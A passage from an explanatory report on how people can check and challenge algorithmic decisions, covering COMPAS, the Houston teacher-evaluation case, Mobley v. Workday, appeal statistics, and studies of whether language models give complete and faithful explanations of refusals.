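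Jackson and Mendoza replied for the developer that the guide gave a "clearly informal description" and that adjustments to the variables were beyond its scope (quoted in Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*). They also pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, while Rudin and colleagues had counted charges. When Rudin's team redid part of the analysis with arrests, a link between criminal history and the score became somewhat clearer.

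The exchange exposed mistakes on both sides that publishing the model would have prevented. The developer's guide gave an equation that the tool didn't use, and skilled critics had tested the tool with the wrong kind of record. A defendant with a few weeks before sentencing would probably do no better than those critics. Rudin and colleagues reported in 2020 that the developer was trying to make its model public under a patent, but Severson still described the weights as proprietary in 2026.

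### Rodríguez and Loomis

The COMPAS questionnaire for Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner, contained a wrong answer. According to Rudin and colleagues, he noticed it only after the board had refused him parole. He needed someone to recalculate his score with the correct answer, which no validation study could have done.

A published formula would have let him do that himself, but publication does not prevent mistakes. Rudin and colleagues describe a California case in which someone mistyped a defendant's criminal history into a simple, public scoring system. The court released the defendant, and he killed a bystander before his trial.

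Eric Loomis challenged the use of COMPAS itself. Wisconsin charged him with five crimes in 2013 in connection with a drive-by shooting, and he pleaded guilty to two less serious ones, according to Stanford Rewired's *Data and Discretion*. His sentencing report included COMPAS scores. He argued that relying on them violated his right to due process, partly because he could not examine how the tool had produced them. The developer treated COMPAS as a trade secret, according to the court's opinion, quoted in *Layered Opacity* (2022).

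In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis, holding that considering a COMPAS score at sentencing does not violate due process "if used properly" (quoted in equivant's *Risk/Needs Assessments*). The court required future sentencing reports to warn judges that the developer does not disclose how it weighs the factors, that the scores identify high-risk groups and not particular individuals, and that nobody had yet completed a validation study on Wisconsin's population.

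The court treated the lack of local validation as a reason to use the score cautiously, not to exclude it. It also relied on the judge's freedom to disregard the tool. The law professor Brandon Garrett, quoted by Rudin and colleagues, points out that the judge does not understand the calculation any better than the defence does. If a defendant has joined a drug treatment programme, the judge cannot work out how far that should lower the defendant's risk without knowing how much age and criminal record have already contributed to the score.

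### Using validation evidence in a challenge

Poor calibration gives a challenger the most direct argument about her own score. If a tool predicts 1.9 times as many reoffenders as there are, a reported risk of 20% should be closer to 10.5%. This correction is right only on average, but the tool also applies group statistics to individuals, so an agency that relies on it can hardly object.

She may have a stronger case if the tool works badly for people like her. Fazel and colleagues cite research that found the PCRA poorly calibrated for women and for younger and older people. A 60-year-old could use one of the papers, published in 2017 and subtitled "Overestimating the old, underestimating the young", to argue that the score exaggerates the risk. The title of a 2020 study of 739 women, also included in the review, states that the Static-99R, the revised version of Static-99, "is not valid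 for women".

An agency can also use a sound tool for the wrong purpose. Rudin and colleagues report that officials in Broward County used a COMPAS score designed for parole to make decisions about release before trial. A challenger therefore needs to know which score the agency used and whether anyone has validated it for that decision. For example, a study of how well a score predicts prison misconduct would give little support for using it to sentence someone based on their risk of future crime.

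None of these arguments can prove that she will not reoffend, and a judge who gives the score less weight could reach the same decision from her record alone.

To run her own validation, she would need the scores of hundreds of other people and a way to match those scores with later arrests. ProPublica published such a data set for Broward County, Florida, which is why so much of the research concerns that county. Elsewhere, the agency that uses the tool is usually the best place to ask. Jackson and Mendoza said in 2020 that every agency using COMPAS has full access to its variables, logic and scoring process. The agency may also have commissioned a validation report, as the Bernalillo County jail did.

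Some agencies assess too few people to produce good evidence. Fazel and colleagues cite a guideline that a validation study should include at least 100 people who had the outcome. A county that assesses 50 people a year, of whom 20% reoffend, would need ten years to reach that number, and the tool or the local population could change in that time.

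## How to bring a challenge before a reviewer or a court

A borrower who finds a wrong figure in her file, or a prisoner who learns that his risk score is inflated, still has to persuade someone who can change the decision, such as a manager, regulator, arbitrator or judge. Evidence of a mistake achieves little if none of them is required to consider it or act on it.

### Five points at which a challenge can fail

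Stewart identifies five barriers that can stop a challenge. The table applies them to the loan example, in which the lender's file still includes a car loan the applicant has repaid.

| What is missing | How it could stop the applicant | Stewart's remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | The lender sends a bare refusal | A duty to explain decisions |
| Evidence | The letter mentions her debts, but she can't see the 30% figure or test a lower one | A right to check and test the decision |
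| A forum | The lender has no appeals process | Mandatory routes of appeal |
| Standards | A manager agrees to look again, but no rule says what would change the result | Published standards and a record of past rulings |
| A remedy | The lender admits the mistake and does nothing | A duty to put it right |

An applicant has to get past all five. US credit law requires lenders to give reasons, but it does not make them reopen an application after a credit bureau corrects its file. So when she writes to the lender for an explanation, she should also ask who will review the decision, what evidence would change it, and whether the lender will score her again if the debt figure is wrong.

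### What 168 disputes show about evidence

Stewart argues that researchers and legislators have focused on reasons and neglected the other four barriers, especially the lack of evidence. To examine how much evidence matters, Stewart collected 168 disputes over algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025. They cover employment, housing, healthcare, criminal justice, public benefits, credit and insurance, and online platforms, and 36 arose outside the United States.

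| Evidence the challenger obtained | Succeeded | Failed | Unresolved | Success rate, resolved cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

Challengers with some evidence succeeded in 93% of resolved cases. The only success without evidence was in California in 2021, when public and political pressure made the state reverse mass lockouts from unemployment benefits.

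Explanations seemed to make little difference. Among challengers who had evidence, 94% succeeded whether they received a detailed explanation or none. All four challengers who had a detailed explanation but no evidence lost, though that is too few cases to prove much.

The gap between challengers with and without evidence partly reflects which cases lawyers take on and how Stewart defined partial evidence. Stewart counted a challenger who could say that "the system penalizes applicants over 50" as having partial evidence, and one who could say only that the system was biased as having none. People with specific claims would probably win more often even if they had no better access to the system.

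The definition of success is also generous, since it includes any settlement of at least $50,000, which a company might pay to avoid the cost of a trial. The successes also include events that were hardly challenges, such as Amazon's internal audit of its hiring tool.

The 48 unresolved cases could change these results. If every pending challenger with evidence lost and every one without it won, the success rates would be 72% with evidence and 64% without. That outcome is very unlikely, but it shows how much the 9% figure depends on a few completed cases.

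Stewart reclassified 50 of the cases two weeks later and gave 47 the same rating for evidence, but another person might have rated them differently. The published figures are also inconsistent. For challengers without evidence, the main results give 1 success in 11, another analysis gives 1 in 13, and the full case list contains 1 in 14. Stewart discusses disputes involving Redfin, Macy's and LinkedIn as defeats for people who had evidence, but the case list records all three as having no evidence.

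People without evidence may also have lost for other reasons. Of the 13 defeats on the case list, three were claims by Uber or Lyft drivers that ran into arbitration agreements, and two were complaints to the Federal Trade Commission, which took no action. Better evidence might not have helped these challengers, because they had no forum that would rule on their claims.

The study therefore cannot show how much a right to evidence would improve an applicant's chances. It does support the narrower point that access to evidence depends on who brings the challenge. Government agencies obtained evidence in all 34 of their resolved cases, while 9 of the 32 challengers with private lawyers or no lawyer had no evidence. A refused applicant may therefore do better by taking a specific claim to a regulator, a union or a civil rights group than by suing alone. Stewart's argument from fairness also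 still holds, since a claim should not fail because the challenger could not afford to get evidence.

### The Houston teachers

Stewart's list omits a case in which teachers argued mainly that they could not check their scores. From 2011, the Houston Independent School District, a public school system in Texas, judged teachers partly by their pupils' test results. The software company SAS calculated the scores using a statistical system called EVAAS. The *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas describes how the system worked.

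EVAAS compared the progress of a teacher's pupils with the state average. It then divided the resulting score by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty:

index = EVAAS score / standard error

An index below −2 put a teacher in the lowest of five categories, so scores of −2.01 and −1.99 led to different ratings. The district made low scores a ground for not renewing a teacher's contract, and aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

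The teachers' union and nine teachers sued. Under the US Constitution, a state cannot deprive someone of property, including a protected public job, without due process. Federal courts in the region had already held that a school must explain a dismissal in enough detail for the teacher to show any error. The Houston teachers argued that they could not show errors because SAS kept its formulas and code secret, even from the district.

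The district did not check the scores it received, and it conceded that teachers could not reproduce them. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them either, despite having far more access to the code than any individual teacher. Each score depended on the results of other teachers' pupils, so a teacher would have needed everyone's data to verify her own score. The district had told staff that it could not correct one score without paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might change everyone else's scores.

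The Houston judge relied on a 1982 case in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs over drug tests. Their urine samples had been destroyed, so they could not have them retested. An appeal court overturned the dismissals, although the controllers had received a description of the laboratory's methods and had been able to question its director. The judge held that teachers likewise needed a chance to test their scores themselves.

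The district objected that due process did not entitle the teachers to destroy SAS's business by exposing its trade secrets. The judge agreed, but said the remedy was to overturn the district's policy without exposing the secrets. The district also argued that a hearing officer could disregard the score. The judge found this hard to believe, given the district's targets for removing teachers with low scores.

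This point helps explain why the outcome differed from *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted a secret risk score partly because the judge was free to ignore it. Someone challenging a score should therefore look for evidence of how officials use it in practice, such as targets, written policies, or figures on how often they depart from it.

The teachers lost their other claims. They argued that the scores were so unreliable that using them was irrational, but a government may use a crude tool if it has some rational connection to a legitimate aim, and one of the teachers' experts had accepted that the scores were correlated with teachers' effect on test results. The judge also rejected claims that the system was unconstitutionally vague and violated equal protection.

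The ruling allowed the due process claim to continue, and the parties settled before trial. According to AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the national teachers' union, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that they could not independently test or challenge. It also agreed to pay $237,000 in legal costs.

The teachers won without showing that any particular score was wrong. But their argument works only when a public body takes away something the Constitution protects, so a borrower refused a loan by a private bank cannot use it.

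### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley's case against Workday, which sells recruitment software, tests what private-sector applicants can do instead. He sued in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, issued in May 2025 by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, records that four other plaintiffs over 40 had joined him. They say they applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and that employers rejected them almost every time without an interview.

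The plaintiffs rely mainly on *disparate impact*, the legal principle that a practice can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification, even if nobody intended that. They must identify the practice and show that it caused a difference between groups, which is hard to do from rejection letters.

Workday has tried several times to end or narrow the case. Earlier in 2026 it argued that the federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants in this kind of claim. Judge Rita Lin disagreed, HR Dive reported. In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

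On 22 June 2026, Lin ruled on claims the plaintiffs had added under California's employment discrimination law. Workday argued that the law did not cover applicants outside California. Lin allowed the claims because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs, controls and runs its tools from California. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, explain that she also rejected the argument that Workday's liability depends on the liability of the employers it serves. Under California law, a company that acts for an employer can be directly liable for its own conduct.

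Lin also let one plaintiff, who has asthma and has survived cancer, continue with a disability claim. The plaintiff alleges that hiring software can infer health problems from signs such as medical leave. But Lin dismissed another plaintiff's claim of discrimination against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had not obtained permission to add it. She also struck out a theory that Workday was liable as an employer for how it recruited its own staff. These rulings did not decide whether any of the claims was true.

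The plaintiffs have had less success in obtaining evidence. On 29 May 2026, a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over data from its own bias tests. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, reports that attorney–client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results. A company whose lawyers direct its bias tests may therefore be able to keep the results from the people affected.

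The dispute is now about whether applicants can sue as a group. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to reject the proposed classes and break up the group that has joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny reports that the case involves three features, which two companies built and trained on different data. Each employer configures the features for itself, so Workday says the court would have to examine every job separately. Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation, and did not analyse age because the data Workday disclosed does not include it. Lin is due to hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

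If Workday is right about the missing data, the age claim has a serious weakness. Workday's argument about separate jobs is harder to assess. The research on pymetrics, described earlier, found that results for racial groups varied widely between positions, which supports examining each job separately. But it also found that several employers shared models, and a shared model could harm applicants in the same way at each of them. If Lin breaks up the group, few applicants could afford to prove their cases alone.

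### Whether a human reviewer corrects mistakes

Most people will never take a decision to court, so their best chance may be to ask for a human review. In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues asked people to choose between processes for reviewing university admissions decisions. The processes differed in who conducted the review, how it worked and how long it took. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick answer. These preferences show what people would regard as fair, but not whether human reviewers make fewer mistakes.

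Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, give a reason for doubt. They asked 528 people in the United States to screen candidates for 16 occupations. In each round, a participant had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Four were about equally well qualified, two of them white and two from one other racial group. The fifth was clearly unsuitable. Because participants had to choose three, they ended up favouring one group or the other.

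In most rounds, participants also saw recommendations from a simulated AI system, which the researchers had set to favour one group to varying degrees. The table gives the results for high-status jobs.

| AI recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | Chance that a participant did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately favoured white candidates | 74% | 75% |
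| Always favoured white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately favoured the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Always favoured the other group | 0% | 9% |

Participants matched the AI's bias almost exactly when it was moderate and resisted it only slightly when it was extreme. Even those who considered the recommendations poor often followed them. When the AI always favoured non-white candidates for high-status jobs, these participants were 44.6 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates than they were without recommendations.

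The experiment does not show that people would follow an obviously wrong recommendation, because the AI never recommended the unsuitable candidate. The researchers also excluded the 15% of rounds in which someone chose that candidate. The four suitable candidates were equally good, so using the recommendation to choose between them was reasonable for any one participant. The participants were online volunteers making first decisions. A reviewer handling an appeal has a complaint and perhaps new evidence to consider, but may be reluctant to contradict a colleague.

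Participants who saw no recommendation treated the groups about equally, so an organisation might improve its reviews by having the reviewer assess the file before seeing the score. A borrower could ask for this, though she probably has no right to it.

Health insurance provides figures on real appeals, although they cover all refusals, not only automated ones. KFF, a US health policy organisation, studied private insurers' decisions on whether to approve treatment in advance for people on Medicare, the public programme mainly for those over 65. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023* (2025) reports that insurers refused 3.2 million requests in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.7% of these refusals, and insurers wholly or partly reversed 81.7% of the appealed decisions.

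Appeals reversed about 9.6% of all refusals (0.117 × 0.817). People are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, so the 81.7% reversal rate cannot be applied to refusals that were not appealed, and nobody knows how many of those would have been reversed. Some appeals succeed because a doctor supplies a missing document, so a reversal does not always mean the refusal was wrong. Still, the high reversal rate is a good reason for an individual to appeal, especially if she has new medical evidence.

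Reviewing every decision gives a better estimate of the error rate, because it does not depend on who complains. After its MiDAS software accused thousands of people of fraud between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency re-examined 22,427 automated accusations and found that 93% were wrong. Human reviewers can correct an automated system's mistakes when they recheck the facts of each case. But the accused waited years for that check, and the state had already taken wages or tax refunds from many of them. The state later agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit by people it had accused.

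### The objection that people are opaque too

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argue that people overestimate how transparent human decisions are. A loan officer cannot describe what happened in her brain when she refused an application, yet we accept the reasons she gives. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that an algorithm's decisions need a similar kind of justification, and that demanding an account of its internal workings holds it to a higher standard than people.

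Some participants in Wilson and colleagues' study said the AI's recommendations were unimportant to their decisions. But their choices changed when the AI always went against racial stereotypes, favouring the non-white group for high-status jobs and white candidates for low-status ones. Their chance of favouring white candidates differed by an average of 49.3 percentage points from when they chose without AI. A recruiter who sincerely denies relying on a score could also be mistaken.

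Stewart gives three reasons for treating algorithms differently from human decision makers. An algorithm applies the same rule to thousands of people, which creates patterns that others can check. It produces exact scores, so a tester can measure the effect of a small change. And a lawyer cannot cross-examine it as they could a person.

The first two reasons show that algorithms are easier to test than people, and testing is worth doing where it is easy and reliable. They do not show that a person refused by a human deserves less protection. The cross-examination argument does identify an advantage that human decisions have over scores, but the advantage is limited because few refused applicants ever get to question anyone under oath, and even honest answers may be wrong.

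The objection is strongest against a demand for source code or a full account of how a model works. It is much weaker against a request to see the data, check the calculation and submit evidence, since people can reasonably ask for the same things when a human decides. The Houston judge relied on an existing rule, from a case about urine samples, that an employee must be able to test the evidence against her, rather than inventing a special standard for algorithms.

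## How to judge a language model's explanation of a rule-based decision

Public agencies decide many applications by applying written rules, such as a limit on income or savings. Anyone with the rules and the applicant's file can repeat such a decision. But most applicants see only an explanation, and organisations increasingly have a language model write it. The model receives the rules, the application and the result, and explains why the application failed. Because it did not make the decision, it does not have to report its own reasoning, which is difficult to get a model to do. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) tested whether these explanations help the people who act on them.

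### A true reason that does not help

In one of Arunkumar's cases, a family applies for public housing in the United States. Its income is low enough, but its assets are over the limit and it owns a home it could live in. Under the rules of the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), either fact bars admission. The explanation generated by Gemma-4-12B, a small model that anyone can download, cited the correct regulation and the family's assets above the $100,000 limit, but omitted the home.

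If the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, the agency will refuse it again because of the home. The explanation would not help the family challenge the decision either, because even if the agency had recorded the family's assets wrongly, correcting the figure would not reverse the refusal.

A family cannot make up for owning a home by having fewer savings. The loan example was different because every feature contributed to one total, so a higher income could make up for heavy debts.

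### When an explanation can work

Like the reasons lenders give, these explanations have recourse validity only if changing what they cite could reverse the decision. Arunkumar adds that the person's request must stay the same. For example, a student refused one kind of grant does not have recourse if the only advice is to apply for another kind.

Arunkumar uses *reason* to mean what Sonna and Grastien call an abductive explanation, a minimal set of facts that guarantees the decision. The family was refused for two reasons, its assets and its home. An explanation has recourse validity exactly when it cites at least one changeable fact from every reason. If it misses a reason, the facts in that reason stay the same and are enough for another refusal. If it cites a changeable fact from each, the facts left unchanged no longer guarantee refusal, so some combination of changes must lead to approval.

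A reason can consist of several facts. Under SNAP, the federal food assistance programme, a college student enrolled at least half-time is generally ineligible unless she meets an exemption. If an applicant is such a student, has no exemption, and also earns too much, there are two reasons to deny her, and the first consists of both her enrolment and her lack of an exemption.

| Facts the explanation cites | Could changing them reverse the refusal? |
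|---|---|
| Income | No, she would still be a student without an exemption |
| Enrolment | No, she would still earn too much |
| Enrolment and lack of an exemption | No, she would still earn too much |
| Income and enrolment | Yes |

The third and fourth explanations each cite two facts, but both facts in the third belong to the same reason. A single reason is enough only if it shares a fact with each of the others. For example, if two rules applied only to students, neither would apply to someone who left college.

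### What 20 models wrote

Arunkumar turned seven sets of rules into programs that could decide any case exactly. Three sets covered US benefits (SNAP, public housing and student aid), and four controlled access to documents and computer systems. Arunkumar then drew 420 invented refusals, half with one reason and half with several, and collected 141,750 explanations from 20 models under various instructions. The standard instruction was to write two to four sentences for an official log.

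A language model listed the facts each explanation gave as reasons, and a program calculated whether changing those facts could reverse the refusal. Arunkumar also labelled 200 explanations by hand, and 95% of these labels matched the automated verdicts.

When a refusal had several reasons, the five frontier models gave recourse in 92% to 99% of cases, compared with 44% to 97% for four larger open models and 23% to 70% for eleven small open models. An agency that runs a small model on its own computers, perhaps to save money or protect applicants' data, may therefore send out much worse explanations than one using a frontier model.

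The averages hide a fall as the number of reasons grows.

| Independent reasons for refusal | Small open models | Open models with reasoning switched on | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 59% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 76% | 84% |

The middle column covers four open models that worked through each case before answering. The last row is based on only 34 refusals. The frontier models ran with little reasoning. With more reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 93% on these hardest cases, but Claude Haiku 4.5 rose only from 76% to 78%.

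### Why checking the stated reason misses the failure

On the housing rules, the small open models cited a true reason in 99% of their explanations but gave recourse in only 20%. A reviewer who checked only whether the stated reason was true would have passed nearly all of these explanations, because the problem was what they left out.

Arunkumar measured each check by its AUC, which here is the chance that a working explanation scores higher on the check than a failing one. For the small open models, checking for a true reason had an AUC of 0.93 when there was one reason for refusal, but when there were several, the AUC was 0.49, no better than chance.

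Three other language models made the same mistake when Arunkumar asked them to judge whether the reasons were correct. They gave 84% to 89% of the explanations one of the top two ratings, and their AUCs were between 0.56 and 0.62. When Arunkumar asked instead whether changing exactly the cited facts would get the request approved, GPT-6 Luna's AUC was 0.97 and Gemma-4-31B's was 0.92. The third model, Qwen3.8-27B, reached only 0.67, so an agency should test the model it uses as a judge on cases with known answers.

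A formal legal check can also miss grounds that an explanation leaves out. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2025) describes software that checks whether the reasons in California's food assistance notices are consistent with the law. In one case, the county had stopped a person's benefits because their income was too high. The software confirmed that an income of $2,678.41 was over the $2,082 limit, so the explanation could justify the decision. This check is useful against a notice that misapplies the law, but it does not look for further grounds, so it would probably have passed the housing explanation too.

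Language models also leave gaps when they make the decisions themselves. *RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on deciding cases under written rules. On average, 40.2% of their correct decisions had incomplete justifications, and the best of 18 automated evaluators had an AUC of only 0.57 at detecting them. A sound argument can skip conditions that Zhao and colleagues require, so completeness is a stricter standard in one respect. In Arunkumar's study, 23% of the explanations that gave recourse were incomplete.

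### Asking for every rule

Arunkumar added one sentence to the prompt telling the model to name every rule that caused the refusal. This raised the share of explanations that gave recourse by 14 to 61 percentage points for the 14 open models that had scored below 90%. Gemma-3-12B improved the most, from 23% to 84%. The frontier models had little room to improve and gained at most 5 points.

Even with the instruction, the small models averaged only 43% on the hardest cases. Most of them also cited more facts irrelevant to the refusal than without it, which could lead an applicant to fix things that were never a problem. Asking what the person should change made almost no difference in the three small models tested.

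An agency can do better by having its own software calculate every reason and using the language model only to put the reasons into words. Three small models given the full list of reasons produced explanations with recourse in 95% of cases on average. Applicants cannot run that software, but they can give a chatbot the full rules. Without the rules, Gemma-4-31B's rate fell from 97% to 58% overall and from 100% to 15% on the housing cases. Someone who pastes only a refusal letter into a chatbot could get similarly poor help.

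### Whether the advice works as written

Recourse validity is a lenient standard because it requires only that some change to the cited facts would reverse the decision. An explanation that mentions both the assets and the home but suggests only moving some savings would meet the standard, even though a family would not get the decision reversed by following the suggestion.

Arunkumar therefore extracted the changes that the explanations proposed and reran the rules with exactly those changes. When three small open models were asked what the person would need to change, their advice worked 17% to 21% of the time. In a wider test, 13 models explained the refusal to the applicant at whatever length they needed. Their advice worked in 8% to 56% of cases, although 37% to 95% of the explanations had recourse validity.

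The wider test included two frontier models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna, but not the strongest ones. The models were asked for an explanation rather than advice, so some answers may have failed because they proposed no specific change. Nobody checked by hand whether the software had extracted the proposed changes correctly.

### How real housing rules differ

Arunkumar's cases are invented combinations of facts, drawn as if every combination were equally common, so they cannot show how many real applicants have several reasons against them. The programs also simplify the law, and the housing example shows how much this can matter.

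HUD adjusts the asset limit for inflation under eCFR's *§ 5.618 Restriction on assistance to families based on assets*. HUD's *2026 HUD Inflation-Adjusted Values* lists the 2026 limit as $105,574. Gemma-4-12B gave the $100,000 figure because that was in the rules it received. A real family with $103,000 in assets would be within the 2026 limit, so an agency that used the old figure would wrongly refuse it.

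The ban on owning a home also has exceptions. It does not apply to a family that is offering the home for sale, to victims of domestic violence, or to a family that shows the home is too small, unsafe, or so far from work that living there would be a hardship. Arunkumar's program reduces all this to whether the family owns a suitable home and no exception applies. A useful explanation would tell the family that putting the home on the market could exempt it from the ban. It should also warn that the proceeds of a sale might keep the family over the asset limit.

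Some agencies may not be applying either restriction yet. Both come from section 104 of a 2016 housing act, according to HUD's *HOTMA Income Final Rule*. HUD announced in *Notice PIH 2026-15* (2026) that it would enforce full compliance with that section for most public housing agencies from 1 January 2027.

No advice can help an applicant when facts they cannot change, such as a lifetime ban, are enough for refusal. This was true of 86% of the possible housing refusals with several reasons, a share of combinations, not people. Arunkumar did not measure whether the models told such applicants this.

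### How people use a chatbot's answers

The readers in Arunkumar's study were six language models, not people. When the models were given only one of several reasons for a decision, they chose changes that covered every reason in 1% to 4% of trials. People might be more suspicious, but experiments with chatbots suggest that people often miss mistakes.

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about SNAP. Caseworkers without a chatbot got 49% right, while those who saw chatbot suggestions that were 96% to 100% accurate got 76% right.

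Wrong suggestions did considerable harm. The researchers examined this with 35 questions for which they had a plausible wrong answer from a chatbot.

| Suggestion shown | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 38% |
| Correct | 73% |
| Wrong | 18.5% |

On the four easiest of these questions, a wrong chatbot suggestion cut caseworkers' accuracy from 75% to about 30%. Their estimates of their chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its real accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04. They were also too cautious about correct suggestions, and on hard questions, those whose chatbot was always right scored only 65%.

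The researchers asked participants not to look anything up, so the experiment may overstate the harm where caseworkers have time to check. The experiment was based on a real chatbot. Chen, Esposito and colleagues describe a 14-week pilot of it in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, in which about 65% of the caseworkers with access used it. The real chatbot links its answers to official sources. Such links could have protected the family in the housing example, because the rule about owning a home comes directly after the asset limit in the regulation.

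Members of the public seem to have similar trouble. In an experiment reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants who saw a wrong answer without an explanation or sources agreed with it 78.2% of the time. The researchers deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong, so the figure would probably be lower for ordinary questions. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that people who trusted a chatbot more did worse when it was wrong, and that scepticism and digital literacy helped.

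These experiments tested wrong answers. A true but incomplete explanation may be harder to catch, because a reader who checks the stated reason will find it correct.

### Checking an explanation

An applicant or adviser can check an explanation in six steps:

1. Get the rules that applied on the date of the decision, including current limits and exceptions, and the facts the agency had on file.
2. Correct any wrong facts, then go through all the rules and list every one that would still bar the application. A chatbot can help if it has the full text and instructions to name every rule.
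3. Compare the list with the explanation. If the explanation cites nothing from one of the reasons, acting on it will not be enough.
4. Find a specific change or exception that deals with each reason, and check that it does not create a new problem. If one of the reasons cannot be changed, look for grounds to challenge the decision instead.
5. Apply the rules again to the file with exactly those changes. Asking a strong language model whether they would be enough is a useful second check.
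6. Before spending money or giving anything up, ask the agency to confirm in writing that no other rule would bar the application. Under FindLaw's *§ 24.960.208 Notification to applicants*, a public housing agency must also offer a refused applicant an informal hearing if she asks for one. Gillis Long Desk Manual's *1.4.1 Basic Principles* adds that the person who refused her cannot conduct it.

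## Whether a general-purpose model can say what drove its own decision

Arunkumar could check the housing explanations exactly, because fixed rules had produced the refusals. A lender that has a general-purpose model rate applicants from 0 to 100 has no such rules. But it can prompt the model to explain an applicant's low rating, which it could not do with a credit score. The explanation might be that her debt payments take up too much of her income.

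That answer could describe what lowered her rating, or it could be a common loan officer's reason that a language model can write regardless of what lowered the rating. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it matches what drove the decision and *plausible* if it sounds convincing. An applicant who relies on a plausible but unfaithful explanation may pay off a debt that didn't affect her rating.

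### Checking an explanation against the model's behaviour

One way to test whether an explanation is faithful is to change the factor it gives. If the model's explanation is the applicant's debt payments, a tester can lower them in her file and see whether the rating rises. It helps to see the rating as well as the decision, because changing one factor that did contribute to a refusal may not reverse it, as in the housing case.

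Another test is to change something the explanation leaves out, such as a sentence in the covering letter. If the decision changes, the explanation was incomplete. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) used similar checks, and the results depended heavily on the model and the task. It found no reason to trust free-form explanations that can't be checked this way more than those that can.

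The tester should start a new conversation for each version of the file, because a model that can see its earlier answers may just stay consistent with them. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025), models predicted people's incomes from census data, then rewrote each person's description to change the prediction. Llama 3.3 70B's rewrites had the intended effect on its own predictions 67% of the time in new conversations, and 99% of the time when it could still see the earlier exchange.

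### Counterfactuals that models write about themselves

A rejected applicant may want to know what would have got her approved. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can answer this kind of question about their own decisions. They gave seven models three small prediction tasks: whether a person earns over $50,000, whether a house costs over $1.5 million, and whether a patient has heart disease.

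The income task used only age and education, which gave 1,920 possible combinations. The researchers collected the model's prediction for each one, so they knew the smallest change that would reverse each prediction. They then asked the model for a counterfactual, sometimes specifying that the change should be as small as possible.

| Measure | Asked for any counterfactual | Asked for the smallest change |
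|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals that reversed the prediction, income task, average of all models | 97% | 36% |
| How far o3's successful counterfactuals overshot, as a share of the full range (income, houses, heart disease) | 16%, 42%, 50% | 2%, 1%, 2% |
| Counterfactuals that matched the smallest possible change, average of all models and tasks | 2.9% | 14.9% |

When OpenAI's o3 was free to change a case in any way, it always managed to reverse its own prediction, but it often made extreme changes. When asked what would make a house worth over $1.5 million, it described the largest house in the data, with five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet, 46% of the time. When asked for the smallest change that would reverse its prediction, it usually changed too little, and only about 40% of its attempts succeeded.

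A lender's model that behaved like this might tell the applicant that she would have been approved with an income of $200,000, which could be true but not useful. If asked to be more precise, it might say that cutting her debt payments from 30% to 28% of her income would be enough, but she could make that cut and still be refused.

The models' failures more likely came from not trying to predict their own behaviour than from poor arithmetic or unstable predictions. In 30 samples of reasoning by a DeepSeek model, Mayne and colleagues found that it often wrote as if some other model had made the prediction. Instructing it to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%. Poor arithmetic does not explain o3's failures, because o3 always identified the nearest of four options in a separate test. Unstable predictions do not explain much either, because 91.4% of Llama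 3.3 70B's failed counterfactuals on the income task failed under every wording when the researchers reworded the task 50 times.

### Whether larger models do better

Larger models are often, but not always, better at reversing their own decisions. The table gives results from Dehghanighobadi and colleagues for pairs of smaller and larger models from the same family. The first task has 70 hypothetical decisions, such as whether to grant someone a loan, and the second is the income task with census data. Each figure is the share of a model's counterfactuals that had the intended effect in a new conversation.

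| Family and size, in billions of parameters | Hypothetical decisions | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 and 70 | 33% and 90% | 6% and 67% |
| Mistral, 7 and 24 | 86% and 84% | 68% and 53% |
| Gemma, 9 and 27 | 37% and 84% | Too few to judge, and 100% |

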